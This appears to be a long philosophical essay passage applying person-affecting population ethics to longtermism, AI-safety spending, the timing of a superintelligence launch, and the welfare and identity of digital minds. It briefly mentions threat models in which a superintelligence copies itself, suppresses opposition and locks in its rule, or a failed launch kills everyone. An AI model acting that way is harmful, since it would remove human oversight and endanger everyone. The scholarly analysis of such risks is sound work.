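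The last row of the table concerns the claim that no view requires B, which holds only if preventing extinction leaves the living worse off overall. Suppose that ten people are alive and each would lose 40 units if extinction occurred. A 1% risk of extinction is then an expected loss of 4 units in total, so they are better off giving up 2 units in total to remove it. On the narrow, hard view, B now beats both A and C, and we must choose it. The verdicts of the other views stay the same.

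### How much the living might have to give up

Under the asymmetry, the living don't have to make large sacrifices for B, but they can still be required to make them for C. If both future populations were 10¹⁷ times larger, each would have 10²⁰ people, and the drab future would contain 9 × 10¹⁹ units of misery. If each living person has 40 units left to lose, as assumed earlier, the living could lose 3.2 × 10¹¹ units altogether. They would be required to make that sacrifice for a chance of replacing the drab future with the great one of about one in 280 million on either narrow view, or about one in three billion on the wide views.

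These are the same kind of numbers that made the total view seem to demand so much of us to prevent extinction. A defender of the asymmetry can again argue that the rights of the living limit what we may take from them, but she can't derive that limit from the asymmetry itself.

A requirement to improve the future, however, grows with the number of people who would otherwise live badly, or at least less well. Adding more happy people to the better future does not strengthen the requirement. If C led to 10,000 people at level 10 instead of 1,000, while the drab future stayed the same, the reason to choose C over A would still be 7 on the narrow views and 98 on the wide ones.

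### Longtermism without the value of extra lives

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism in a similar way. They accept that if reducing extinction risk were the only way to influence the far future, their case might depend on controversial views such as the total view. But their main example of trajectory change, making superintelligence safer, would improve lives in a future that would be populous either way, and they argue that this is valuable across plausible views about population. Their argument applies even if someone expects the future to be bad on balance, since a bad future can be made less bad.

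Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. If there would otherwise be 10¹⁴ future lives, the most restricted of their three estimates, every $100 would do as much good as saving 100 lives. The same amount spent on malaria nets saves about 0.025 lives. They acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figures.

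The estimate would need adjusting under the asymmetry, because it combines catastrophes that the asymmetry treats differently. On the total view, an empty future is as bad as a populous one in which average welfare is zero. On Thomas's wide views, the populous future is far worse than a great future in the sense that determines what we are required to do, while the empty future matters only through its effects on living people. To adjust the estimate, we would need to know what share of those catastrophes would leave a large population.

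In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill concede that narrow person-affecting approaches disagree with them. They mean approaches on which two outcomes can't be compared if different people exist in them, and they call such approaches implausible for this reason. But that objection doesn't apply to all narrow views. Thomas's narrow formulas do compare different populations, and they support improving the future whenever enough misery is at stake, though they don't support turning a mediocre future into a better one.

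In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen asks whether longtermism might be true of the value of our options but false of what we ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are high enough, we ought to do what is best. The second row of the table above shows how a narrow, soft theorist could resist this argument. With 1,000 people at +1 in the drab future, C has 88 more units of expected welfare than A, but on this view we may still choose A. Raising the stakes wouldn't change this, because a permitting reason doesn't become a requiring reason by getting bigger.

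Tremlett (2025) hosted a written debate between these positions, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. The researcher Michael St Jules used the asymmetry to argue that preventing extinction would save billions of people, but improving the future could help astronomically more descendants. MacAskill objected that, because of the non-identity problem, improving the future wouldn't benefit those descendants. St Jules answered that on a wide view it is still better for the better-off people to exist instead, and that we can have reason to prevent bad lives whoever would have lived them. These two replies correspond to the terms S and M in Thomas's formulas, and an advocate of C needs at least one of those terms.

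### Whether anyone can change the trajectory

The example assumes that 2 units buy the same reduction in the chance of a drab future as in the chance of extinction. This may be its least realistic feature. An asteroid programme has a clear goal, and extinction is permanent, but the effect of trying to improve the values or institutions of the distant future may disappear within a century.

Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, argues that this is usually true of our actions. The chance that an act has a given long-run effect normally falls as the effect gets larger, and if it falls fast enough, astronomical effects add almost nothing to the act's expected value. He illustrates this with a bell curve centred on zero and a standard deviation of ten lives saved. The chance of saving more than fifty lives is then less than one in a million, and the chance of saving billions is too small to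 matter. He thinks research on persistence suggests that most acts have no large and lasting effects, though he doesn't claim that every act fits such a curve. Effects may also wash out as we look further ahead, and we may be unaware of the options that would do the most good.

Thorstad's best candidate for an exception is the Space Guard Survey, which found about 95% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across for $70 million. This is a problem for longtermists who accept the asymmetry, because the project with the clearest long-run effect is an instance of B. Thorstad notes that someone who sees nothing good or bad in ensuring that future people exist might not value it in the way longtermists do.

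Greaves and MacAskill answer the worry about washing out by pointing to *persistent states*, conditions that the world can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. Extinction is one. Rule by a superintelligence could be another, since a superintelligence would never age and could copy itself and suppress any opposition. If the world is about to settle into one of several such states, and we can make a better one more likely, the effect won't wash out. We could also pay for research into what would work, or save the money until a good opportunity appears.

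A more general worry is that we may be overlooking something important. Greaves and MacAskill observe that a medieval longtermist would probably have overlooked the value of science and might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. They answer that an unnoticed possibility is like any other missing information, and that we can still act reasonably on what we know. This answer is less reassuring about C in particular, because an attempt to improve the distant future's values could easily make them worse, whereas an asteroid survey is unlikely to cause extinction.

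Much therefore depends on how likely the world is to get locked into particular values or institutions soon. In the debate that Tremlett hosted, Mogensen suggested that, without a lock-in event, the effects of efforts to shape values are far more likely to fade than those of efforts to prevent extinction. MacAskill thought lock-in this century "quite a bit more likely than extinction", either because advanced AI could enforce institutions permanently or because whoever first settles a star system could defend it indefinitely. Mogensen guessed that extinction is at least as likely. Neither offered much evidence, and it is hard to see what evidence there could be yet.

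In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) accepts that improving the futures in which we survive is probably less tractable than ensuring survival, but thinks that it has greater scale and is more neglected. His point about neglect has some force for anyone who accepts the asymmetry. People alive now have strong selfish reasons to pay for B, since extinction would kill them. In the debate, he calculated that if Americans value their own lives at the government's figure of about $10 million each, they should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. Other participants doubted that a figure designed for small risks could be used this way. Still, nobody alive has a comparable interest in whether lives go well in ten thousand years.

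The worked example shows roughly how much lower tractability matters. Suppose 2 units spent on C would convert only a fraction of drab futures into great ones, while the same sum spent on B would still remove the whole extinction risk. On the total view, we would have to choose B. On the wide views, we would still have to choose C over the status quo if the fraction were more than 2%. On the narrow views, the fraction would have to be more than about 22%, because only the miserable lives count.

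## Advanced AI when only people now alive are counted

Making AI safer could protect people alive today as well as later generations. We can test how much of the case for caution depends on later generations by assuming that only people who already exist count. This assumption is much stronger than the asymmetry, because it also ignores children who will be born whatever we do and any misery in the distant future. It implies that a superintelligence that killed everyone and then created a galaxy of suffering minds would be no worse than one that only killed everyone.

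The two positions give more similar answers when later lives would all be good, because on a hard view the happiness of contingent people can't justify making necessary people worse off. So if the future contains little misery, calculations that count only the living also roughly match what a hard view implies.

### How much to spend on safety

Economists usually value reductions in the risk of death by what people pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This total is called the value of a statistical life, and American government agencies use figures of around $10 million when they assess safety rules.

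Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this value to AI. The value implies that the average American should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

In Jones's model, a selfish person divides her income between consumption and safety for ten years and then faces a single risk of extinction. With no spending, the risk is 1%. Half of it is unavoidable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. When he varied the assumptions at random in ten million simulations, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in nearly two-thirds of the simulations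 and zero in a third, essentially because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. Adding one later generation, as large as the present one, raised the baseline figure from 15.8% to 29.5%.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the value of life Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000, but lowering their risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The reason seems to be that the model sets the benefits of ten years' spending against the loss of only one year's consumption. If we count all ten years, the best choice under the baseline assumptions is to spend nothing, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the lower of the two medians from a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, optimal spending in the corrected model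 is about 8% of GDP a year. So a selfish society might still have reason to spend heavily on AI safety, but a 1% risk isn't enough to justify it unless each dollar reduces the risk by more than he assumes.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similarly large figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that even at AI experts' lowest estimates of the risk, a social planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove it. But this figure is for eliminating the risk completely, which may not be possible. The planner also pays forever, so the calculation extends beyond the lifetimes of people now alive.

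Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, assume that money can reduce the risk quite cheaply. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and use published estimates to put the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade at about 1%. They propose a package of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, at a cost of less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to the United States then works out as follows:

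1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes after ten years and we discount it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
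5. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is about $517 billion, which is still more than the package costs.

The weak step in this argument is the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure only as a minimum that the package would plausibly achieve, and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. On Jones's baseline assumptions, $400 billion would reduce the risk from AI by only about 0.005 points, a twentieth as much. But Jones bases his estimate on what an entire year's GDP would achieve, so it doesn't account for cheap first steps, many of which probably remain because governments have spent so little on these risks. AI safety and governance also make up at most $10 billion of the package. At the same prices, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 0.002 points, or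 one in 50,000.

Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to appeal to the value of future generations at all, because that argument would also justify sacrifices that voters would never accept. They argue that policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by almost as much as policy based on that argument. The best measures against extinction also save many lives in the near term, and each further measure tends to reduce the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. If one measure would halve the first chance and another would halve the second, whichever we adopt first removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, and the other then removes only 0.25.

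These numbers are illustrative, and "almost as much" is a judgement about diminishing returns that nobody has measured. Some measures would clearly be harder to justify if governments counted only the living. The main example is refuges in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation, since they would save very few of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley suggest funding these with what citizens would willingly give for posterity. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

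### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Counting only people now alive makes a much bigger difference to decisions about when to launch superintelligence. Delay harms them in a way it doesn't harm later generations, because some of them will die before the launch.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that without a medical breakthrough everyone now alive will die within decades. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

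His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, the difference between a global life expectancy of about 73 and a median age of just over 30. If a superintelligence worked as intended, it might cure ageing and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, and at a constant rate of 0.07% a year people would live another 1,400 years on average. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

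(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true if p is below about 97%.

The threshold depends almost entirely on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it would add only 20 years to the remaining 40, the same calculation gives a threshold of one in three. The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. If a failed launch instead left people with lives as bad as the 1,400-year lives would be good, the threshold would fall to about 49%. Bostrom notes that digital copies of people might live far longer than 1,400 years, which would raise the threshold.

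### When waiting is worthwhile

We don't have to choose between launching now and never launching. A delay gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, and we can work out how much safer it has to become for the delay to benefit people now alive. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch and m1 the rate after a successful one. At a constant death rate m, people live another 1/m years on average, so m0 is 1/40, or 2.5%, and m1 is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. Let p be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and f the amount by which p falls each year. Now compare launching today with waiting for a short time d:

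1. Launching today gives each person (1 − p)/m1 expected years.
2. Waiting gives her d more years of ordinary life, less a negligible amount for the chance that she dies in that time. It also makes the launch safer, which is worth f × d/m1 years.
3. But she has a chance of m0 × d of dying before the launch, which costs her m0 × d × (1 − p)/m1 years.
4. If we multiply everything by m1/d, we find that waiting is better when **f > m0(1 − p) − m1**.

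If p is 20%, the right-hand side is 2.5% × 0.8 − 0.07%, so waiting is better as long as the risk is falling by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year. During a year's delay, 2.5% of people die, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch. The 0.07% is subtracted for the extra year of ordinary life.

This agrees with the formula in Bostrom's appendix. He assumes that safety work removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year, so p falls exponentially at a rate r and f equals r × p. The rule is then to launch once p has fallen to a fixed threshold, (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). His formula gives the following waiting times, in years.

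| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if risk is now 50% | Wait if risk is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 0 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 5% | 32% | 0 | 8.8 | 18.0 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Delays are longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. In the second row, where the risk starts at 50%, people wait almost nine years and then launch with a 32% chance that everybody dies. They stop waiting because they expect another year of safety work to save fewer of them than old age and disease would kill.

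Nobody knows how quickly safety work reduces the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model around this uncertainty using estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the modelled scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. In Gan's alternative, a lab puts all its computing power into safety research for a while, then follows the usual development schedule. As its computing power grows, the lab needs a smaller share to keep to that schedule and can use the rest for more safety research. This delays each step by no more than a year and leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to keep monthly risk under a set ceiling. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

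If p is 75%, then under Bostrom's assumptions a year's wait is worthwhile for people now alive as long as the risk falls by about half a percentage point. In Gan's scenario it falls by 67 points. If that scenario is even roughly right, people who care only about their own survival should insist on the delay. However, the scenario's numbers are forecasters' judgements, and if safety research were less productive, the plan would either exceed the ceiling or miss the deadline.

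### Discounting and quality of life

Some people care less about benefits the further off they are, and life after superintelligence might be better as well as longer. Bostrom adds both to the model. The next table uses his formulas to show the best delay, in years, when the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year.

| Life after a successful launch | No discounting | 3% annual discount rate |
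|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.4 | 11.3 |
| Twice as good | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Without limit | 9.1 | 3.6 |

In the first row, discounting makes people more cautious. It shrinks the value of the distant centuries they could gain but hardly affects the next few decades, which they could lose. In the other rows it makes them less cautious, because a delay also postpones the better life. Without discounting, quality makes little difference, since the extra centuries already outweigh almost everything else. Even an unlimited improvement in quality wouldn't justify launching immediately at a risk of 50%. A better life after launch makes it more important that people survive until the launch and that it succeeds, and for the first few years waiting raises the chance that both happen.

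So far, every year of life has counted equally, so 1,400 years have been 35 times as valuable as 40. But few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately, which suggests that people value additional years less the more they already have. Using estimates from health economics, Bostrom finds that accounting for this lengthens the best delays and lowers the risk at launch, but not dramatically.

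Bostrom also considers cases where the rate of safety progress changes over time. Researchers can probably learn most after they have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because they can then test the system and use it to help with the work. In that case, the best policy is often to pause for a few months or years at that stage. In many of his scenarios, people now alive would also benefit from reaching that stage sooner, a combination Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly managed pause could push development into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. If a treatment for ageing arrived without superintelligence, far fewer people would die while waiting, and a much longer delay could be worthwhile.

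Remaining life expectancy also varies widely around the average of 40 years. If p is 20% and we still assume a constant death rate, someone who expects to live another ten years should want to launch unless the risk is falling by more than 7.9 percentage points a year. For someone who expects another 60 years, the figure is 1.3 points. Bostrom adds that poor and sick people have less to lose and more to gain, so giving priority to the worse off generally favours an earlier launch.

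### If only the survival of humanity counts

Suppose instead that we care only about whether humanity survives, not about individual deaths. Without superintelligence, humanity has a 0.1% chance of going extinct each year, and a successful launch would remove that danger. We should then wait as long as the launch risk, p, is falling by more than 0.1% × (1 − p) a year. At p = 20%, that threshold is 0.08 percentage points a year, compared with 1.9 when we count only people now alive.

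If launching advanced AI carries a 20% risk at first and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, launching after about eight months is best for people now alive, even though the risk is still 19%. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait 29 years, until the risk is below 1%. About half of the people alive at the start would have died by then.

Bostrom is better known for taking an impersonal perspective, which counts everyone who might ever live. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considers technological delay from this perspective. Bostrom now describes the paper as showing that even a very long delay can be best if it lowers existential risk. If a good future would last a billion years, making it one percentage point more likely is worth ten million years of it, far more than a delay of a few decades would lose. Safety therefore matters more than speed,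 because the years that people now alive would lose are such a small part of the total.

The asymmetry can support either date, depending on the version. Suppose later people would have good lives whenever we launched. On a hard view, we ought to choose the date best for necessary people. That date would be somewhat later than eight months, because necessary people include children who will be born soon whatever we decide, and they have more years to lose. On a soft view, the good lives of later generations give us a permitting reason to wait, so we may choose any date from that one to the end of the 29 years.

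On either version, the possibility that a failed launch would fill the future with miserable minds gives us a requiring reason to wait, however short the lives of people now alive. A calculation that counts only people now alive omits this reason, which may be the most important one that the asymmetry gives us.

### Objections to the standard

Most of Bostrom's critics accept his arithmetic but object to what he chose to measure. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström complains that Bostrom counts only people alive today and assesses their interests mainly by how long and how well they would live, with little regard for what they want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to a thousand, and he expects most of them would think we were out of our minds for asking.

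Häggström also objects that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. The comparison with surgery strengthens his point, because a patient decides whether to have an operation even when the surgeon believes it would raise the patient's life expectancy. People who launched a superintelligence would be making that decision for eight billion people, many of whom might refuse.

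Other readers, in online discussions with Bostrom, asked who would benefit. The model assumes that everyone gets the longer life. If only one person in ten did, launching would still raise average life expectancy at any risk below about 77%, but nine in ten would have faced that risk without benefiting. One reader pointed out that the simple model also gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the plan monstrous, though it seems better than the gamble in one respect, because humanity would survive.

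Bostrom replied that the model shows only what would raise life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to read the 97% as an acceptable risk. He added that killing people by lottery may be worse than allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected outcomes are the same, and that egalitarians would object to such unequal results. These are good reasons not to carry out the plan. They also suggest that life expectancy leaves out much of what matters, even to someone who cares only about people now alive.

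Several readers argued that people want their children to have good lives and want humanity to continue, and that a calculation based on the interests of the living should include those wishes. Bostrom's paper discusses part of this objection. An old person might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, but a young person might want an earlier one for the sake of his parents, and Bostrom expects such concerns roughly to cancel out. This reply covers concern for living relatives but not the wish that there be later generations at all, which has no counterpart in concern for parents. If Scheffler is right that our own activities would lose much of their point without successors, fulfilling that wish is also part of what makes life go well for people now alive.

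In the same discussion, Bostrom said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting standard as correct, or as his all-things-considered view. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that when ethics is complicated it helps to work out what each part implies on its own. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. The paper also warns that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström anticipated this defence and considers it too convenient, since an author is responsible for which calculations he publishes first. His worry about how policymakers might use the paper is reasonable, but it isn't a reason to think the calculation is wrong.

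Even a little concern for later generations can make a much longer wait acceptable. One reader suggested assuming that people now alive would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who comes after them. If the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth of its value each year, people who count only their own years should wait 8.8 years and launch at a risk of 32%. If they gave up a tenth of the life expectancy this plan gives them, they could wait almost 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16%.

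## Creating large populations of digital minds

Advanced AI could also add to the population directly, if some AI systems had lives that went well or badly for them. Nobody knows whether any do. Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide* contrasts the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks consciousness is unlikely to emerge from computation, with the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks conscious machines are possible and sees a small chance that some already exist. Even a conscious system might not have welfare. In SciTechDaily's *We May Never Know if AI Is Conscious, Says Cambridge Philosopher*, Tom McClelland gives the example of a self-driving car that experiences the road but has no good or bad feelings about it. We can still ask what the asymmetry would imply if software minds with welfare were possible.

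There could soon be a great many digital minds. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was a 50% chance of conscious computer systems by 2050. They expected that within five years of the first one, such systems could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. The sample probably overrepresented people who already took the subject seriously. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) projects hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but it counts systems with observable traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, whether or not they are conscious.

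### Four plans

Suppose we can choose between four plans, none of which affects anyone who exists already:

- *None*: we create no digital minds.
- *Modest*: we create a billion minds at +1.
- *Happy*: we create a billion different minds at +5.
- *Mixed*: we create yet another billion, of which 900 million are at +5 and 100 million are at −5.

The table shows which plan we ought to choose from each pair. For the total view, we assume that we ought to choose the better outcome. For the narrow and wide views, we use Thomas's formulas.

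| Pair | Total view | Narrow view | Wide view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or Modest | Modest | either | either |
| None or Happy | Happy | either | either |
| Modest or Happy | Happy | either | Happy |
| None or Mixed | Mixed | either | either |
| Modest or Mixed | Mixed | either | Mixed |
| Happy or Mixed | Happy | Happy | Happy |

On a wide view, we don't have to create a billion minds, but if we do, they should be the happier ones. A narrow view requires nothing of us except in the last row, where Mixed contains 500 million units of misery that Happy doesn't. Mixed also has less happiness than Happy, so nothing offsets the misery. On the Harm Minimization View, which doesn't allow offsetting, Mixed is worse than all three other plans.

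Misery is a particular danger with software because a developer who misjudges one design can copy the mistake a billion times. On Thomas's treatment of risk, Mixed is equivalent to a plan with a 10% chance that the whole billion will be at −5 and a 90% chance that all will be at +5. If testing the design first could remove that risk, then even on a narrow view the eight billion people now alive would have to give up as much as 500 million units between them for the tests, or about a sixteenth of a unit each. Someone who thinks it especially bad to risk making *everybody* miserable will want them to give up more.

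A fifth of the experts who answered Caviola and Saad's question on the welfare of digital minds expected it to be negative overall in the first decade, although the typical answer was mildly positive. The pessimists' reasons included painful training and designers who care only about usefulness. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a computer emulation of a human brain, called Emma, whose developers confine her, deceive her and alter her goals to make her safe. They argue for a strong presumption against creating such systems and then aligning them with human goals, and say we should delay until we know how to do it ethically.

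The asymmetry makes this delay easier to justify. The good lives that would have existed in the meantime give us no requiring reason to hurry, so the main losses are to existing people who would have benefited from the minds' work. Even those losses might be avoidable if unconscious AI could do the same work. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) recommends building AI with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, similarly argues in the L.A. Times that developers have no right to bring a new species of conscious beings into the world (*If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it*, 2026). On the asymmetry, a future full of useful but unconscious machines needn't involve any moral failure, though on the total view it might forgo most of the welfare we could ever have created.

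*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains why that welfare could be so great. Digital minds could reproduce in moments, think thousands of times faster than we do and feel pleasures that human brains can't produce. They could also run on little energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 times as many months of life.

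Once such minds existed, the asymmetry would no longer limit their claims on us. They would be necessary people in later decisions, and a government that divided its resources according to need might have little left for humans. On a hard view, this foreseeable loss is a reason not to create them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives digital minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. They think humans might find this at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because a digital economy could be so rich. If the compromise left humans better off than they would have been without digital minds, a hard view might even require us to create the minds for the humans' sake. But it would be difficult to make sure the far larger population keeps to the agreement.

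### Helping a mind or making another one

We may not know how many digital minds there are or which are the same, though the four plans assume that we do. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or just another instance of the original. Shiller points out that one model on one cluster of chips could play the role of virtual friend to a hundred users. He counts a hundred minds in that case, though mainly because roles are easier to count than hardware.

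Suppose a digital mind called Iris is due to run for one more year, but we have enough computing power for a thousand years of experience. We could run her a thousand times faster, so that she experiences a thousand years, or run 999 copies beside her for one year each. Both options take about the same amount of computation. If each year is equally good, the two options are equally good on the total view. On the asymmetry, we have a requiring reason to choose the first option, because it greatly benefits someone who exists anyway, but almost no requiring reason to choose the second if the copies are new people.

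The comparison between Modest and Happy has a similar problem. Suppose both plans use the same template, except that Happy changes one setting so that the minds enjoy their work more. If the same billion minds would exist under either plan, they are necessary people, and even a narrow view requires us to change the setting. If the change creates different minds, a narrow view allows us to leave the setting as it is. We can usually tell whether two possible human children would be the same person by checking whether they would come from the same egg and sperm, but we have no equivalent test for software.

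Death is just as unclear. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) asks what would count as death for a being that can branch into several copies and restart from an earlier backup. If a company deletes one of two copies that separated an hour ago, it may have killed somebody or only erased an hour of somebody's experience.

Thornley offers an argument that these puzzles refute person-affecting views. Such views make our obligations depend on who is identical to whom, but in hard cases there is no fact about that, only a convention, and our obligations can't depend on a convention. He has some sympathy for this argument but doesn't rely on it. A defender could answer that our reasons depend on how closely one mind continues another, which is a matter of degree. The reason to change the setting would then weaken gradually as the two sets of minds became less alike.

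### Thornley's fission dilemma

Thornley's main argument begins with a human case adapted from Parfit. Surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. The two people, Lefty and Righty, would both have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness would continue unbroken in both.

| Option | Anna, before any split | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | – | – |
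| Uneven split | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Even split | 10 | 60 | 60 |

Thornley first argues that the even split is better for Anna than no split:

1. If only Lefty survived the operation, Anna could look forward to 10 and then 90, which is better than 80.
2. Adding Righty, whose life is also good, doesn't make this worse for her. She would have no reason to bribe the surgeon to throw away half her brain. So the uneven split is better for her than no split.
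3. The even split is better for her than the uneven one, because it has more welfare in total and shares it equally.
4. So the even split is better for her than no split.

A person-affecting view now has to say how Lefty's and Righty's welfare counts:

- *Both are new people.* Their good lives then give no requiring reason to split, and Anna's own score falls from 80 to 10. A hard view forbids the even split and a soft view doesn't require it. But it is better for Anna, the only person who exists either way, and good for both of the others.
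- *Only one is new.* The two halves could be exactly alike, so nothing would tell us which.
- *Each counts for half.* The even split then scores 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, and we get the same implausible verdict.
- *Both count in full, as continuations of Anna.* The even split scores 130, which is the right result. But making happy successors is now a way of benefiting an existing person, and so it can be required.

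The first three answers abandon the idea that made person-affecting views attractive, that we should do what is better for people. The fourth brings back the demands of the total view. If the billion minds in Happy were all successors of one existing mind, they would be worth five billion units to a necessary person, and it would be wrong to choose None. We might have to make a happy copy of one person instead of relieving another's suffering. We might even have to divide everyone with a wonderful life into a vast number of successors whose lives were barely worth living.

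Small chances of a long future would become just as demanding. Thornley imagines that humans reproduce by dividing every 70 years, and that if humanity survives there will be 10¹⁷ wonderful 70-year stretches of life, each continuing the life of someone now alive. Eight billion divided by 10¹⁷ is 8 × 10⁻⁸. So we would have to give up nearly everything good in our present lives for a one-in-12.5-million increase in the chance of that future. (Thornley's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a slip.)

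These results assume that we add up welfare and must maximise its expected sum. Defenders of person-affecting views can reject those assumptions, but Thornley replies that supporters of the total view could reject them too, and so avoid the original problems without adopting a person-affecting view.

### Ways out of the dilemma

In a comment on Thornley's paper, Michael St Jules suggests counting the best-off successor in full and each further one for less. If the second counts for a fraction *r*, the third counts for *r*², and so on. Applied to Anna, this gives:

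| Weight of the second successor | No split | Uneven split | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 105 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 107 | 112 |
| 1 | 80 | 110 | 130 |

A weight of zero is hard to accept. In *Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?*, Gustafsson and Kosonen (2022) argue that it is better for you if both halves of your brain survive in people with good lives than if only one does. Any weight between 0.6 and 1 is consistent with that judgment and ranks the three options as Thornley does. At 0.7, even an infinite number of successors would count for at most three and a third times as much as the best-off one, so the demands can't grow without limit.

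This seems to be the best reply available, but it lets how much Lefty's life matters to Anna depend on whether Righty exists. Thornley thinks it should depend only on how Lefty is related to her. He also shows that reduced weights give bad results when the successors are miserable. If Lefty would otherwise be alone at −100, and we could instead have Lefty at −180 and Righty at −10, counting each of the pair for half gives −95, which looks like an improvement. St Jules suggests that we might count every miserable successor in full, which avoids this problem. It also fits the asymmetry, since copying a miserable mind many times shouldn't make each copy's misery matter less.

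St Jules also denies that dividing people into many mediocre successors is as bad as creating a mediocre population of strangers. He argues that the division is worse for nobody and resembles giving one person a very long life that is barely worth living at each moment. If that seems repugnant, he says, the problem is how we add up welfare within a life. Thornley answers that we should also consider the successors, each of whom continues somebody who could have had a wonderful life. St Jules's argument is stronger when the people who make the sacrifice are also the ones who benefit, but it doesn't help when we must choose between copying one person and treating another's illness.

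Digital copying might also differ from dividing a brain. If Iris keeps running on her own hardware while we start a copy elsewhere, we have a reason to say that she is the original and the copy is new. But if the company pauses her, loads her file onto two new machines and wipes the old one, neither successor has a better claim to be Iris than the other, as with Lefty and Righty.

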